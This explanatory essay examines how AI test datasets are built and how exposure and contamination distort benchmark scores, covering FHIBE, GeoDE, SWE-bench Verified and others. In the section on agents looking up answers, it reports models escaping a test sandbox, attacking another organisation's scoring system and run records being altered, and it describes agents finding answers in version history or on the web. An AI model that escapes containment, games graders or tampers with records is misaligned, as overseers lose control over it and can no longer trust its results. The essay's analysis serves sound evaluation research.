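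Builders have reasons to document little. Datasheets take time to write, and Gebru and colleagues admit that they can expose an organisation to legal risk. A company that scraped faces without asking, for example, would be recording evidence against itself. Using AI to write datasheets could save some time, but it is risky. The best of the 24 systems that Arda and colleagues tested scored 0.709 out of 1, and the systems tended to fill in fields that the paper had left blank. Newer models will probably do better, but invented entries are particularly harmful in provenance records because they hide the fact that information is missing.

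Many benchmark builders describe their tests fairly well but make it hard for others to check them. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, with 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each, and at least two reviewers had to agree on every score. Documentation averaged 10.1, just above the 10 they consider reasonably good, although almost no benchmark included standardised metadata. Implementation averaged 6.1, and 17 benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce the original results.

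MMLU, whose questions students copied from the web, got the lowest score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose builders recruited contractors through a freelancing site, scored 11.0. Two benchmarks are weak evidence that purpose-built data explains the difference, and the criteria themselves award points for involving experts. A high score means that a benchmark is well described and usable. Reuel and colleagues didn't judge whether a test measures what its builders claim.

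### Can builders fit the story to the data?

Even a complete datasheet may be misleading if the builder wrote it after collecting the data. Andrews and colleagues object that builders can adjust such documents to suit the data they ended up with. For example, a team might want a test for adults of all ages but recruit hardly anyone over 60. If it then described the result as a benchmark for people of working age, its failure to recruit older people would look like a sensible choice of scope. Gebru and colleagues tried to prevent this by advising builders to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, and Pushkarna and colleagues want data cards to grow alongside the dataset. But readers of a finished document can't tell whether the builders followed that advice.

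Andrews and colleagues' advice to write down the purpose before collecting data would help here too. Their purpose statement covers the builders' motivation, the composition they want, the permitted uses and the intended users. Other researchers could review it before collection starts, just as journals review the study plan in a registered report before there are any results.

An outside ethics board approved FHIBE before collection began, and Andrews and colleagues published the principles behind it in early 2023. Hutiri and Hoag's account is more credible because they admit that Sony missed its target for the 50 groups. Outsiders still have to take Sony's word that this was the original target, which a dated public statement would have let them check.

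Purpose statements would work for scraped benchmarks too, because a builder can list the websites and filters before copying anything. They can't help with benchmarks that already exist, and reviewers would have to accept that plans sometimes change for good reasons. Timing is the harder problem, because NeurIPS now requires Croissant's responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submission, when the data already exists. Reviewing plans would mean involving the conference months or years earlier. It would be easier to ask builders to post a dated statement before they start, which reviewers could later compare with the finished dataset.

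## Which kind of data better reflects the people and situations a system will meet?

Test data can represent only a particular population, such as the customers of one shop or everyone who posts photographs on Flickr. Neither scraping data nor collecting it with consent determines which population that is. For FHIBE, Sony aimed for 50 groups of roughly equal size to compare them with each other, and that mix doesn't match the people of any real place.

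### Representative or balanced?

In a representative sample, people and conditions occur about as often as they do where the system will be used. If 5% of a shop's customers are over 75, about 5% of the people in the sample should be over 75, and if the shop's cameras hang from the ceiling, the pictures should show people from above. A balanced sample has about the same number of people from each group, however rare the group is. The shop needs a representative sample to predict how many mistakes its system will make in a year, but it will probably need a balanced one to find out whether the system works worse for older customers.

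Barocas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test of 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every group A item right and every group B item wrong scores 90%. That score is accurate for a population with the same mix, but it hides the failure on group B.

A tester can use results from a balanced test set to estimate a system's error rate across a population by multiplying each group's error rate by its share of that population and adding the results. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested Microsoft's gender classifier on a roughly balanced set of portraits. It was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women, 6.0% of darker-skinned men, 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men, or 6.3% overall. An older US government benchmark, IJB-A, contained 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With the same error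 rate in each group, the classifier's overall error rate on a set with that mix would have been about 2.2%.

A representative sample of 500 people may include only five from a rare group, and weighting cannot turn five people into a reliable estimate for that group. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics the builder recorded. If the older people in a sample are unusually healthy, giving them more weight will not show how the system handles frail ones.

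### What people don't put on the web

Widely used scraped image sets such as ImageNet come mostly from North America and Western Europe. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traces another imbalance to people's reasons for posting pictures. People upload pictures that are exciting, unusual or likely to get a reaction, and have little reason to share a photograph of a dustbin. A benchmark of household objects scraped from the web will therefore tend to show unusually photogenic examples. The stoves in ImageNet, for example, look less used than those in the photographs that Ramaswamy and colleagues collected themselves.

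Builders can add a further bias when they use software to choose the images. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, most large face datasets began with images selected by a face detector. If the detector tends to miss people with dark skin or people looking away from the camera, the benchmark will underrepresent them and make the systems it tests look better than they are. IJB-A's builders avoided this bias by not using a detector, and they also aimed for geographic diversity, but 79.6% of the people in the dataset still had lighter skin.

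Careful selection can improve a scraped dataset only as far as the available pictures allow. GeoYFCC, another scraped dataset, contains Flickr images from 62 countries, selected to make the collection more diverse. Most of those countries are European, however, and 20 of the 1,197 tags cover 34% of the dataset.

### Asking people for photographs

For GeoDE (Geographically Diverse Evaluation), a team from Princeton University and Meta AI paid more than 4,500 workers, recruited through the company Appen, to photograph 40 kinds of object, including chairs, stoves, spices and shopfronts. The workers sent in 61,940 photographs from six regions: Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The team aimed for similar numbers of each object from each region, and the average is about 260 photographs per combination.

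The researchers wanted objects that look different around the world, so they searched existing datasets for candidates. In one method, they trained a model on pictures from every region but one and checked whether it performed poorly on the missing region. In another, they tested whether a model could predict the region from the object. They dropped wild animals such as camels, which workers in some regions couldn't photograph, and combined churches, mosques and temples into "religious building".

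Ramaswamy and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell GeoDE pictures from GeoYFCC pictures, and it was right 96.3% of the time. As the researchers point out, this doesn't prove that scraping makes pictures look different, because GeoYFCC also has a different mix of regions and objects. The classifier also can't show which set is closer to everyday life. It did almost as well, at 96.1%, on DollarStreet, a set of household photographs that professional and volunteer photographers took in 63 countries. But when the team plotted pictures of the same object from the same region, GeoDE overlapped much more with DollarStreet than with GeoYFCC, which suggests that scraping accounts for part of the difference.

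GeoDE also revealed regional gaps in the accuracy of the models of the time. CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that matches pictures with text, named the object correctly in 85.8% of the European images but only 78.7% of the African ones. A model the team trained on part of ImageNet scored 69.9% for Europe and 62.7% for Africa. The gaps were far larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but 60% in Africa, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. These results are too old to measure current AI, but they show that an average can hide large differences between regions and objects.

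The design affects how far the gap generalises. The seven-point gap is probably larger than it would be for a random list of objects, because the team looked for objects that vary between regions. GeoDE's African images come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, because the researchers chose countries partly by where Appen already had workers. People without a smartphone could not take part, because contributors had to take new photographs with Appen's app.

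In a further experiment, the researchers replaced most of the ImageNet pictures in their model's training data with GeoDE pictures. The model's average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 87.8% on GeoDE test images, but only from 60% to 69% on DollarStreet. The comparison is rough, because the DollarStreet test covered only 13 kinds of object. But the model had probably learned something about GeoDE's style of photograph as well as how stoves and dustbins look around the world. A purpose-built test can favour systems that suit the way its data was collected, just as a scraped one can.

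### A careful scrape

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two older datasets, IJB-A and Adience, which is a benchmark for guessing age and gender from photographs. They labelled one picture of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, about 22 of its 500 people, and 7.4% of Adience.

Gender Shades introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of parliamentary portraits of 1,270 people. Of these, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. The balance came from the choice of six countries, which ranked near the top for women's share of parliament and were chosen to cover the two ends of the skin-tone scale. A surgical dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type.

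All three commercial classifiers in the study did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. None had an error rate above 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. The two older benchmarks included too few darker-skinned women to affect an overall score much.

The choice of countries tied skin tone to photo quality. Only 3.1% of people in the European part of the set had darker skin, against 86.2% in the African part, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. A classifier could therefore have failed because of the photographs rather than the faces. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and 91 of the 437 people had lighter skin. Microsoft's classifier still misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. This supports their conclusion, but the evidence is weaker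 for lighter-skinned women because there were only about 27 of them, and a classifier with a true error rate as high as 10% could get them all right by luck.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is balanced, but it isn't representative of any general population. It contains no children and nobody from Asia or the Americas. Buolamwini and Gebru call it an "optimistic sample" because official portraits have steady light and people who face the camera, and they expected higher error rates on ordinary pictures. The benchmark is well suited to showing that a fault exists, since a system that fails on easy pictures will probably do no better on hard ones, but poorly suited to estimating how often the fault will occur in everyday use.

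### Who is missing when everyone has to agree

Asking for consent gives a builder more control over the sample, but it also removes people from it. FHIBE's rules removed several groups before anyone had seen an invitation:

- Children. In their separate account of the project's workers, Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, explain that it is difficult to ensure a minor's informed consent.
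- Vulnerable adults, meaning people whose disability, illness or other circumstances might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse or neglect.
- People who failed an English test. All the project's materials were in English, and participants had to get at least two of three multiple-choice questions right, with two attempts.
- Residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, where laws such as the Illinois biometric act may have deterred Sony.

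Each rule has a reasonable motive, but together they exclude much of the world's population, including the roughly one sixth who live in mainland China. The English test probably shifted the sample towards educated and young people in many countries, although the datasheet doesn't report how many people failed. A scraped dataset can include all of these people because its collectors don't ask for consent. A company that plans to use a pose estimator in a care home can't assume from a good FHIBE score that the estimator will work well for the residents.

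Some people refuse to take part, and they may differ from those who agree. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response or consent bias. Suppose that 20% of the people a builder invites agree, and that a face detector misses 4% of them but would miss 6% of those who refuse. The true error rate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.6%, but the test will show 4%. The bias equals the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two rates. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers would make the 4% estimate more precise but no closer to 5.6%.

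Sony can't calculate this bias for FHIBE, because it has no pictures of the people who declined. The bias may be small for a body detector, if willingness to take part has little to do with body shape. It could be larger for faces, because people who cover their faces for religious reasons may be less willing to publish their portraits. Being honest about the risks may even increase the bias. Sony's invitations had to warn people that strangers might use their pictures for deepfakes or to deceive others online, and a vaguer invitation would probably have attracted a larger number of cautious people.

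Recruiters then have to fill the groups with whoever remains. FHIBE ended up short of older people and people with lighter skin. Sony randomly discarded pictures from groups that had more than it needed, but it had no similar fix for groups with too few. The shortage of older people matters because the models that Alice Xiang's team tested on FHIBE tended to do better on younger people, as she reported for Springer Nature Communities. The benchmark is therefore least precise in an area where testing has found problems.

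A collection can also be lopsided even when its totals are balanced. Sony set its vendors' diversity targets for the whole collection, not for each person. In Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), the researcher Julienne LaChance recalls vendors who delivered a range of skin tones but only white people swimming or doing yoga, while others stood in front of generic backdrops. On such a set, a tester couldn't tell whether a pose estimator had trouble with swimming or with white people. The team responded by defining 1,234 groups that combined identity with context. These may have guided the collection well, but FHIBE averages only about eight images per group, which is too few for separate error rates.

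Balancing a dataset also means recruiting small groups more heavily. If a group makes up 2% of the population but 10% of the dataset, the builder has to recruit its members at five times the average rate. Those people may be tired of such requests, and some can't meet them. Barocas and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which many people with disabilities were unable to record and upload video or speech samples that could have improved systems for people like them. A speech benchmark that recruits through an app could therefore miss the speakers whose speech the software recognizes least accurately. More advertising would mostly attract people who can already use the app, but the builder could pay someone to help others with the recording.

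### What photo instructions leave out

Builders who commission pictures have to tell people what to photograph, and the instructions can make the test easier than real life. GeoDE's workers had to photograph one object at a time, in good light, without blur or obstruction, and the object had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. A kitchen-cleaning robot will see a half-hidden pan in a dark corner. CLIP's seven-point gap between Europe and Africa appeared under GeoDE's favourable conditions, and GeoDE's pictures can't be used to test whether clutter would widen it.

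Sony allowed more varied scenes in FHIBE but still set many rules. Cameras needed at least eight megapixels and had to have been released in 2011 or later. Sony rejected pictures taken with fisheye lenses or digital zoom, pictures with filters or prominent logos, and most blurred pictures. Each photograph shows one or two participants, and the team used image-generation software to paint over bystanders. These rules protect people and make the labels more reliable, but they also exclude crowds and footage from fisheye security cameras, so FHIBE can't be used to measure how well a detector works on either.

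Good conditions can also hide differences between groups. Barocas and colleagues note that poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, so testing only in good light would understate the gap. FHIBE's records let a tester look for such effects within the range of conditions the dataset covers. A scraped set usually contains more poor-quality pictures but has no reliable record of the conditions, so a tester can see that the system failed but not why.

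### How much can 40 people show?

FHIBE's 1,981 people split into 50 groups is an average of about 40 per group. If a system is right for 90% of the people in a group of 40, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or about 9 percentage points. The system's true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 99%.

FHIBE has more pictures than people, which helps a little, but pictures of the same person aren't independent evidence. If a face detector misses someone because of a birthmark, it may miss them every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per person and ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how alike one person's results are. FHIBE has 10,318 images, or about 206 per group. With 5.2 images per person and ρ = 0.5, those 206 are worth about 66 independent images, and the margin is 7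 points. The margin would be 4 points if all the images were independent, and it goes back to 9 if all of a person's results are identical.

Comparing groups is even harder. If one group of 40 scores 90% and another scores 80%, the margin on the difference is more than 15 points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. Reducing each group's margin to 3 points would take about 384 people per group, or about 19,000 in total, nearly ten times as many as FHIBE has. The older groups have wider margins because they have fewer people.

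A tester who compares all 50 groups at the 95% level should also expect two or three to look unusual by chance, even if the system treats everyone alike. In GeoDE, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that for 31 of the 40 objects, CLIP's accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. When they raised the threshold to 99.9% to allow for the number of comparisons, 21 objects remained. GeoDE's regions are large enough to support its finding of a 7-point gap in CLIP's accuracy between Europe and Africa. If the workers were spread evenly, each region had about 750, and the margin of error on that gap would be about 4 points even if each worker counted only once.

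FHIBE is still useful despite these limits. A tester can combine groups, for example by comparing people over a certain age with everyone else, and will detect large faults even in small groups. Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for darker-skinned women came from about 270 people, and a fault of that size would stand out with far fewer. But a company can't conclude from 40 people per group that its system has no gaps. FHIBE's margins of error are at least easy to calculate, because its records identify each person. Many scraped sets don't, so a tester may not know whether 200 pictures show 200 people or 20.

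### Exam questions and freelance projects

For tests of language models and AI agents, the population to be represented often consists of tasks. MMLU's questions came from practice material that students copied from the web, so they represent what exam boards and websites publish for free. A medical licensing exam covers much of the knowledge a doctor needs but little of a doctor's daily work. MMLU was not designed to match any job, so a high score is weak evidence of how much of someone's work a model could do.

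*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from the freelance work that people do through the website Upwork. The researchers, mainly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, posted a job advertisement for each of 43 categories of work and hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. The freelancers sold them samples of past projects for $15 to $200 each. The team also used 33 good examples of digital work that it found elsewhere online, with their creators' permission.

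After several rounds of checking, 240 projects remained, including product designs, animations, floor plans and video games. Each consists of a written brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

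This method gets much closer to real work than exam questions do, but consent and practicality narrowed the sample here too. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves a team or talking to the client, and most legal work because it contains personal information. They could use only projects that freelancers were authorised to share, which probably excluded much confidential work. Freelancers may also have preferred to offer projects that went well.

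The team dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which they thought would make them uninformative. That is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but because the index doesn't include this work in proportion to its share of Upwork's market, the automation rate understates how much of that market AI could handle.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, while models already scored near the maximum on many knowledge benchmarks. Exam scores would therefore have been a misleading guide to how well agents could do freelance work. The ranking of the agents was less informative, since the leader had completed six of 240 projects and the next two agents five each. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

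Mazeika and colleagues argue that the index is representative partly because its projects, which took people an average of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, were about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. That evidence looks weaker now that the Center for AI Safety has found that the success rate of AI agents did not fall as projects got longer. The models did some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. If the type of work matters more than its length, the score depends largely on the mix of categories. The index matches the market less well on that mix, because it leaves out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories.

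## Does newly collected test data stay unseen by models?

A test can match the market for freelance work perfectly and still give a misleading score if the AI system has already seen the answers. New test data only partly solves this problem. A model can't have trained on a question before anyone wrote it, but the question may be based on an old web page, the test's builder may publish it, or an AI agent may look up the answer during the test.

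### How exposure changes a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 200 of them, with their answers, were in a model's training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the rest. That makes 190 + 480 = 670 correct answers, a score of 67%, which is 7 points above its accuracy on the unseen items. In general, the score is s × a + (1 − s) × b, where s is the share of items in the training data, a is the model's accuracy on them and b is its accuracy on the rest. The inflation is s × (a − b), or 0.2 × 35 = 7 points here.

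This assumes that the 200 items are about as hard as the other 800, but questions that circulate widely online may be easier. If the model would have got 75% of the 200 right without having seen them, it would have scored 63% overall, and exposure added only 4 points.

A rival model that had no exposure to the items and scored 65% would rank below this model, even though the rival is better at new questions. The usual margin of error doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for exposure to them.

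A tester can write fresh questions and compare the model's score on them with its score on the original test, but a small fresh set may not show whether a gap is real. If the model scores 67% on the original test and 60% on 200 fresh questions, the 95% margin on the difference is about 7.4 points, so the 7-point gap could be chance. With 1,000 fresh questions, the margin falls to about 4 points, and the tester could be fairly confident that the gap is real.

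### Five ways for answers to reach a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort exposure into five types by which precautions fail to stop it. The last two columns of this table show how these types apply to newly collected data.

| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Does new collection prevent it? | After public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data includes the items, or paraphrases or translations of them | Yes | Open |
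| Derivative | The training data includes the material from which the builder wrote the items | Only if that material is new or unpublished | Open, if the source material is public too |
| Temporal | The training data covers an outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Only for models trained before the outcome | Open to every later model |
| Distributional | The items are new but follow a pattern that is very common in training data | No | Open, and more so if others copy the format |
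| Acquired | The model gets the answer during the test | Partly, since there is no copy online to find | Open, unless the tester blocks access |

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private prevents only direct exposure. In their example, the builder of a private clinical genomics benchmark wrote the questions from published case reports. Nobody leaked the questions, but ordinary web crawls already included the reports, so a model could remember the answers. The argument is mostly right but slightly understates the value of privacy, because an agent that searches the web during a test can't find a copy of a benchmark that nobody has put online, even if it can still find the sources.

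Angulo and colleagues count a model's earlier access to a test's source material as contamination only when it lets the model reach its score without using the ability the tester claims to measure. A test of medical knowledge can reasonably reward a model for having read medical journals, but a test of diagnosis shouldn't reward it for remembering how a particular patient's case ended.

Some of FHIBE's older photos may have been in models' training data before Sony collected them. But Sony's annotators marked the joints and outlined the bodies only after collection began, so a pose estimator can't have learned those labels from the web before the release. For many vision tests, leaked labels matter more than leaked images, so old photos with new labels are safer test data than old exam questions with their original answers.

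Collecting new test data helps least against models that rely on familiar patterns. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which models that did well on newly written maths problems often failed when someone changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. Newer models may cope better, but test builders can't assume that a new question requires new reasoning. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers choose such changes before scoring and report results on both the original and altered items. A clearly lower score on the altered items suggests that the model relied on the pattern. The paper sets no threshold, because how much a drop matters depends on the test's purpose.

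### After the builder publishes the test

Once test data is published, it can end up directly in models' training data, even if the original files are later deleted. Other people will have copied the questions, translated them and discussed them on forums. They may also have built new benchmarks from them. For example, a model that trained on MMLU's questions has also seen part of MMLU-Pro.

Training on paraphrased test items can inflate a model's scores as much as training on exact copies. Angulo and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) on reworded test items. Its performance rose to the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and filters that look for matching text would have missed the reworded items. Developers can also fit a model to a published test without training on it, by repeatedly choosing whichever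 version scores best.

Access rules such as FHIBE's make test files less likely than MMLU's to end up in a web crawl, but one careless user could still post a copy.

### Looking up the answer

AI agents can run programs and browse the web, so a model can pass a test by finding answers it never saw in training. Angulo and colleagues group these cases by how far the model has to go to find the answer. Sometimes the answer is in the test environment itself. In a coding test, for example, the project's version history may contain the fix the model has to write. Restricting access to later versions of the code lowers scores, which suggests that some models had been using them.

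Sometimes an agent searches the web during a test and finds the benchmark with its answers. Carefully filtering the training data doesn't prevent this, and neither does releasing the benchmark after the model's training cut-off. The main defence is to disconnect the agent from the internet, which isn't possible when the test is about using the internet.

In the most extreme case, an agent breaks out of the test environment. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox, the isolated system they were supposed to work in, and broke into another organisation's infrastructure. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. The testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings. Angulo and colleagues rightly say that one incident can't show how often this happens,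 but it does show that isolation can fail against a capable system.

A dataset's builder can't guarantee in advance that no model will look up the answers, because that depends on the model, its tools and the settings of each run. FHIBE's datasheet can describe the pictures, but it can't show whether a particular tester let an agent search for them. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to read the records of each run and publish what they found along with the score. They don't count telling the model not to cheat as a safeguard, because the tester would then be relying on the good behaviour of the system being tested. In the July incident, even the records were unreliable because someone or something had altered them.

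### Sending the questions to the model's developer

To test a commercial model, testers usually have to send every question to the company that runs it. The company then has a copy of the questions and could work out the answers even if the testers withheld them. The same applies when testers upload FHIBE's pictures to a commercial vision service.

To keep their test data out of training, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran *GIM*, Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, only through services whose agreements forbid training on the data. Outsiders can't easily check whether a provider complies, but such an agreement is better than the verbal promise OpenAI gave about FrontierMath.

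Some benchmark builders also expose the answers to models by using AI to write the questions. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's o3 to draft, criticise and screen medical questions, and also tested o3. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write questions from textbooks and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them, then tested both. There is no sign that the companies trained on these drafts. But a question can be on a developer's servers before the public sees it, and a model may find it easier to answer questions that it wrote itself.

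### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI's ability to do software engineering. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a real report of a problem and the code from before the fix, and tests check the model's solution. OpenAI hired engineers to select the 500 from 1,699 tasks in an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and published them in August 2024.

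In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task and the original human repair, and had up to 15 turns with each model to get it to reveal what it remembered. Another AI model rated how much each one revealed. For the most serious cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away, and people read the examples that OpenAI published.

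For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description. Gemini returned the corrected rule for valid usernames when GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's ID. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. One of these required a specific parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

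The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so exposure of this size could account for as much as half a year of apparent progress. But some of the 31 may have been lucky or educated guesses, and exposure may have helped with easier tasks too. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much exposure inflated scores overall. The experiment shows that the models remembered some tasks, but not that they would have failed them otherwise.

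Keeping SWE-bench Verified private would not have kept its tasks unseen. The repairs were on the code-sharing site GitHub before anyone built the benchmark, and developers train coding models on GitHub's code. Each task's ID contains the project's name and the number of the original change, so even a model that can complete a task from its ID alone may have learned the repair from GitHub rather than from the benchmark.

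Meta's researchers saw something similar in MLE-bench, a test built from past machine learning competitions. According to their April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions in some competitions. They scored 52.0 and 40.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 18.6 and Meta's own Muse Spark 15.8. Meta has an interest in explaining away a poor result, and its researchers don't say how much of the gap came from memory. Still, the explanation is plausible because competitors often publish their winning solutions.

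OpenAI initially recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. Its researchers found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. The company later withdrew the recommendation because, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests, for example, demand details that the instructions never mention. OpenAI attributes these faults to the tasks' origin, since programmers wrote the original reports and tests to work with each other, not to evaluate models. It now hopes experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically as tests. Tasks written this way would match their tests, and their solutions would stay off the web until someone published them.

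### Does writing new questions lower the scores?

In a well-known early experiment from 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new maths word problems designed to match GSM8K, a popular public set at primary school level, and tested models on both. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, as one would expect if they had trained on the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Exposure to a famous benchmark therefore doesn't always inflate scores much, perhaps because a model that can solve the problems gains little from remembering them.

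Wang and colleagues built LiveClin, a medical benchmark, using case reports from the first half of 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. Its 6,605 multiple-choice questions follow 1,407 patients from the first examination to long-term treatment, and 239 physicians checked the questions. The team plans a new edition every six months.

In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues used the same process to write questions from reports of different dates, which makes the comparison better than most. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when the reports were published before its training cut-off, and nearly 10 points less when they were published later. The researchers attribute the gap to two causes: the model may have read the older reports, and its medical knowledge may have been out of date for the newer ones. Testers could separate these causes by giving the model current treatment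 guidelines during the test. If the gap remained, memory of the older cases would be the more likely explanation.

LiveClin's protection also expires. A model with a 2026 cut-off may have been trained on every report behind the first edition, even if it was never trained on the questions. A new edition fixes this only for models whose training ended before the new reports appeared, so the team has to keep writing new editions.

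### GIM's public and private problems

Experts wrote GIM's 820 problems from scratch, and the team split them into 615 public and 205 private problems to watch for models that do suspiciously well on the public set. Patel and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on the two sets, using a statistical method that accounts for problem difficulty. Across 47 configurations of 22 models, the two estimates correlated at about 0.97.

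All 820 problems were still private when the team ran the models, so none of the models could have trained on the "public" ones. The correlation shows that the public and private sets measure the same thing, but it doesn't yet show how much publication inflates scores. If a model released next year does much better on the public set, the likely explanation will be its exposure to those problems.

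A model's two ability estimates can also differ without any exposure. The median gap was 0.13, and 5% of the gaps were above about 0.45, on a scale where GIM's whole leaderboard spans about 3 units. Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. By a rough calculation from the margins they report, that threshold would be about 0.12 for a typical model, so around half of the models in their own clean sample would have triggered a review. The rule may work as a first filter, but a flagged model isn't necessarily contaminated. A public-side advantage that appears in a company's newer models but not its older ones would be a stronger sign of contamination.

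### How testers look for exposure

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test items. Developers usually look for shared runs of words, known as n-grams, and remove documents that match. This catches exact copies, but it misses translations, paraphrases and source documents that give the same facts in other words. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models because the companies keep it secret.

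Builders can make a benchmark easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file. Developers can then remove the benchmark by filtering out documents that contain the code, and testers can ask a trained model to complete it. A model that can do so has almost certainly trained on a document containing the code, although that document may not have included the answers. The tester learns little if the model fails, because people who copy a question into a forum post seldom copy the code with it. OpenAI recommends both canary strings and password protection for published benchmarks, but both depend on developers' cooperation.

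Likelihood tests don't need the training data. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and text it has memorised tends to get an unusually high one. It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, since common phrases also score highly. A 2024 method by Yonatan Oren and colleagues avoids this problem by using the order of the questions. A model that has never been exposed to the benchmark should have no tendency to assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Without exposure, the chance that the model finds the published order more probable than all of 999 random shuffles is 1 in 1,000.

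The result is hard to dispute, but the method works only when the model learned the file in its original order, so it will miss a model that trained on shuffled or scattered questions. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't release.

Testers who can only query a model can check whether it has seen a test item by hiding part of the item and asking for the missing part. Islam and colleagues used this method to check their 1,854 new questions on machine learning and finance. They showed three leading models a question with some of its options and asked them to guess the next wrong option. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a correct guess suggests that the model has memorized it.

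The models guessed correctly much less often on the new questions than on three older benchmarks, but they still sometimes succeeded. Islam and colleagues suspect this is because some lists of options follow a predictable pattern, such as a series of numbers. Testers therefore need a baseline from fresh questions before they treat a correct guess as evidence that a model has seen the test. The check also can't detect whether a model has read the source textbooks. Such a model may know the right answers but would still fail to guess the wrong options, which Islam and colleagues' software invented.

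Comparing models with different cut-off dates avoids some of these problems. Suppose an older model's training data ends in January and a newer model's in December. The newer model will probably be better overall. But if it leads by 5 points on items from before January and by 15 on items from between the two dates, general ability probably doesn't explain the extra 10 points. The tester still has to decide whether the newer model remembered the answers or learned something useful from the later data.

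*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tests models on 2,967 questions about 495 companies' annual reports. The questions and answers stayed private until publication. Software searches each report for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Across 20 models, accuracy was 77.9% when the passages contained what the model needed and 12.0% on the 575 questions where they didn't. If the models had memorised the answers, missing passages should have mattered much less.

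Spörer also compared accuracy by report date and country. Older reports have had longer to enter training data, but models were no more accurate on them. Accuracy was 76.8% for 2021 reports, 77.4% for 2022 and 81.0% for 2023. No model did unexpectedly well on any one country's reports.

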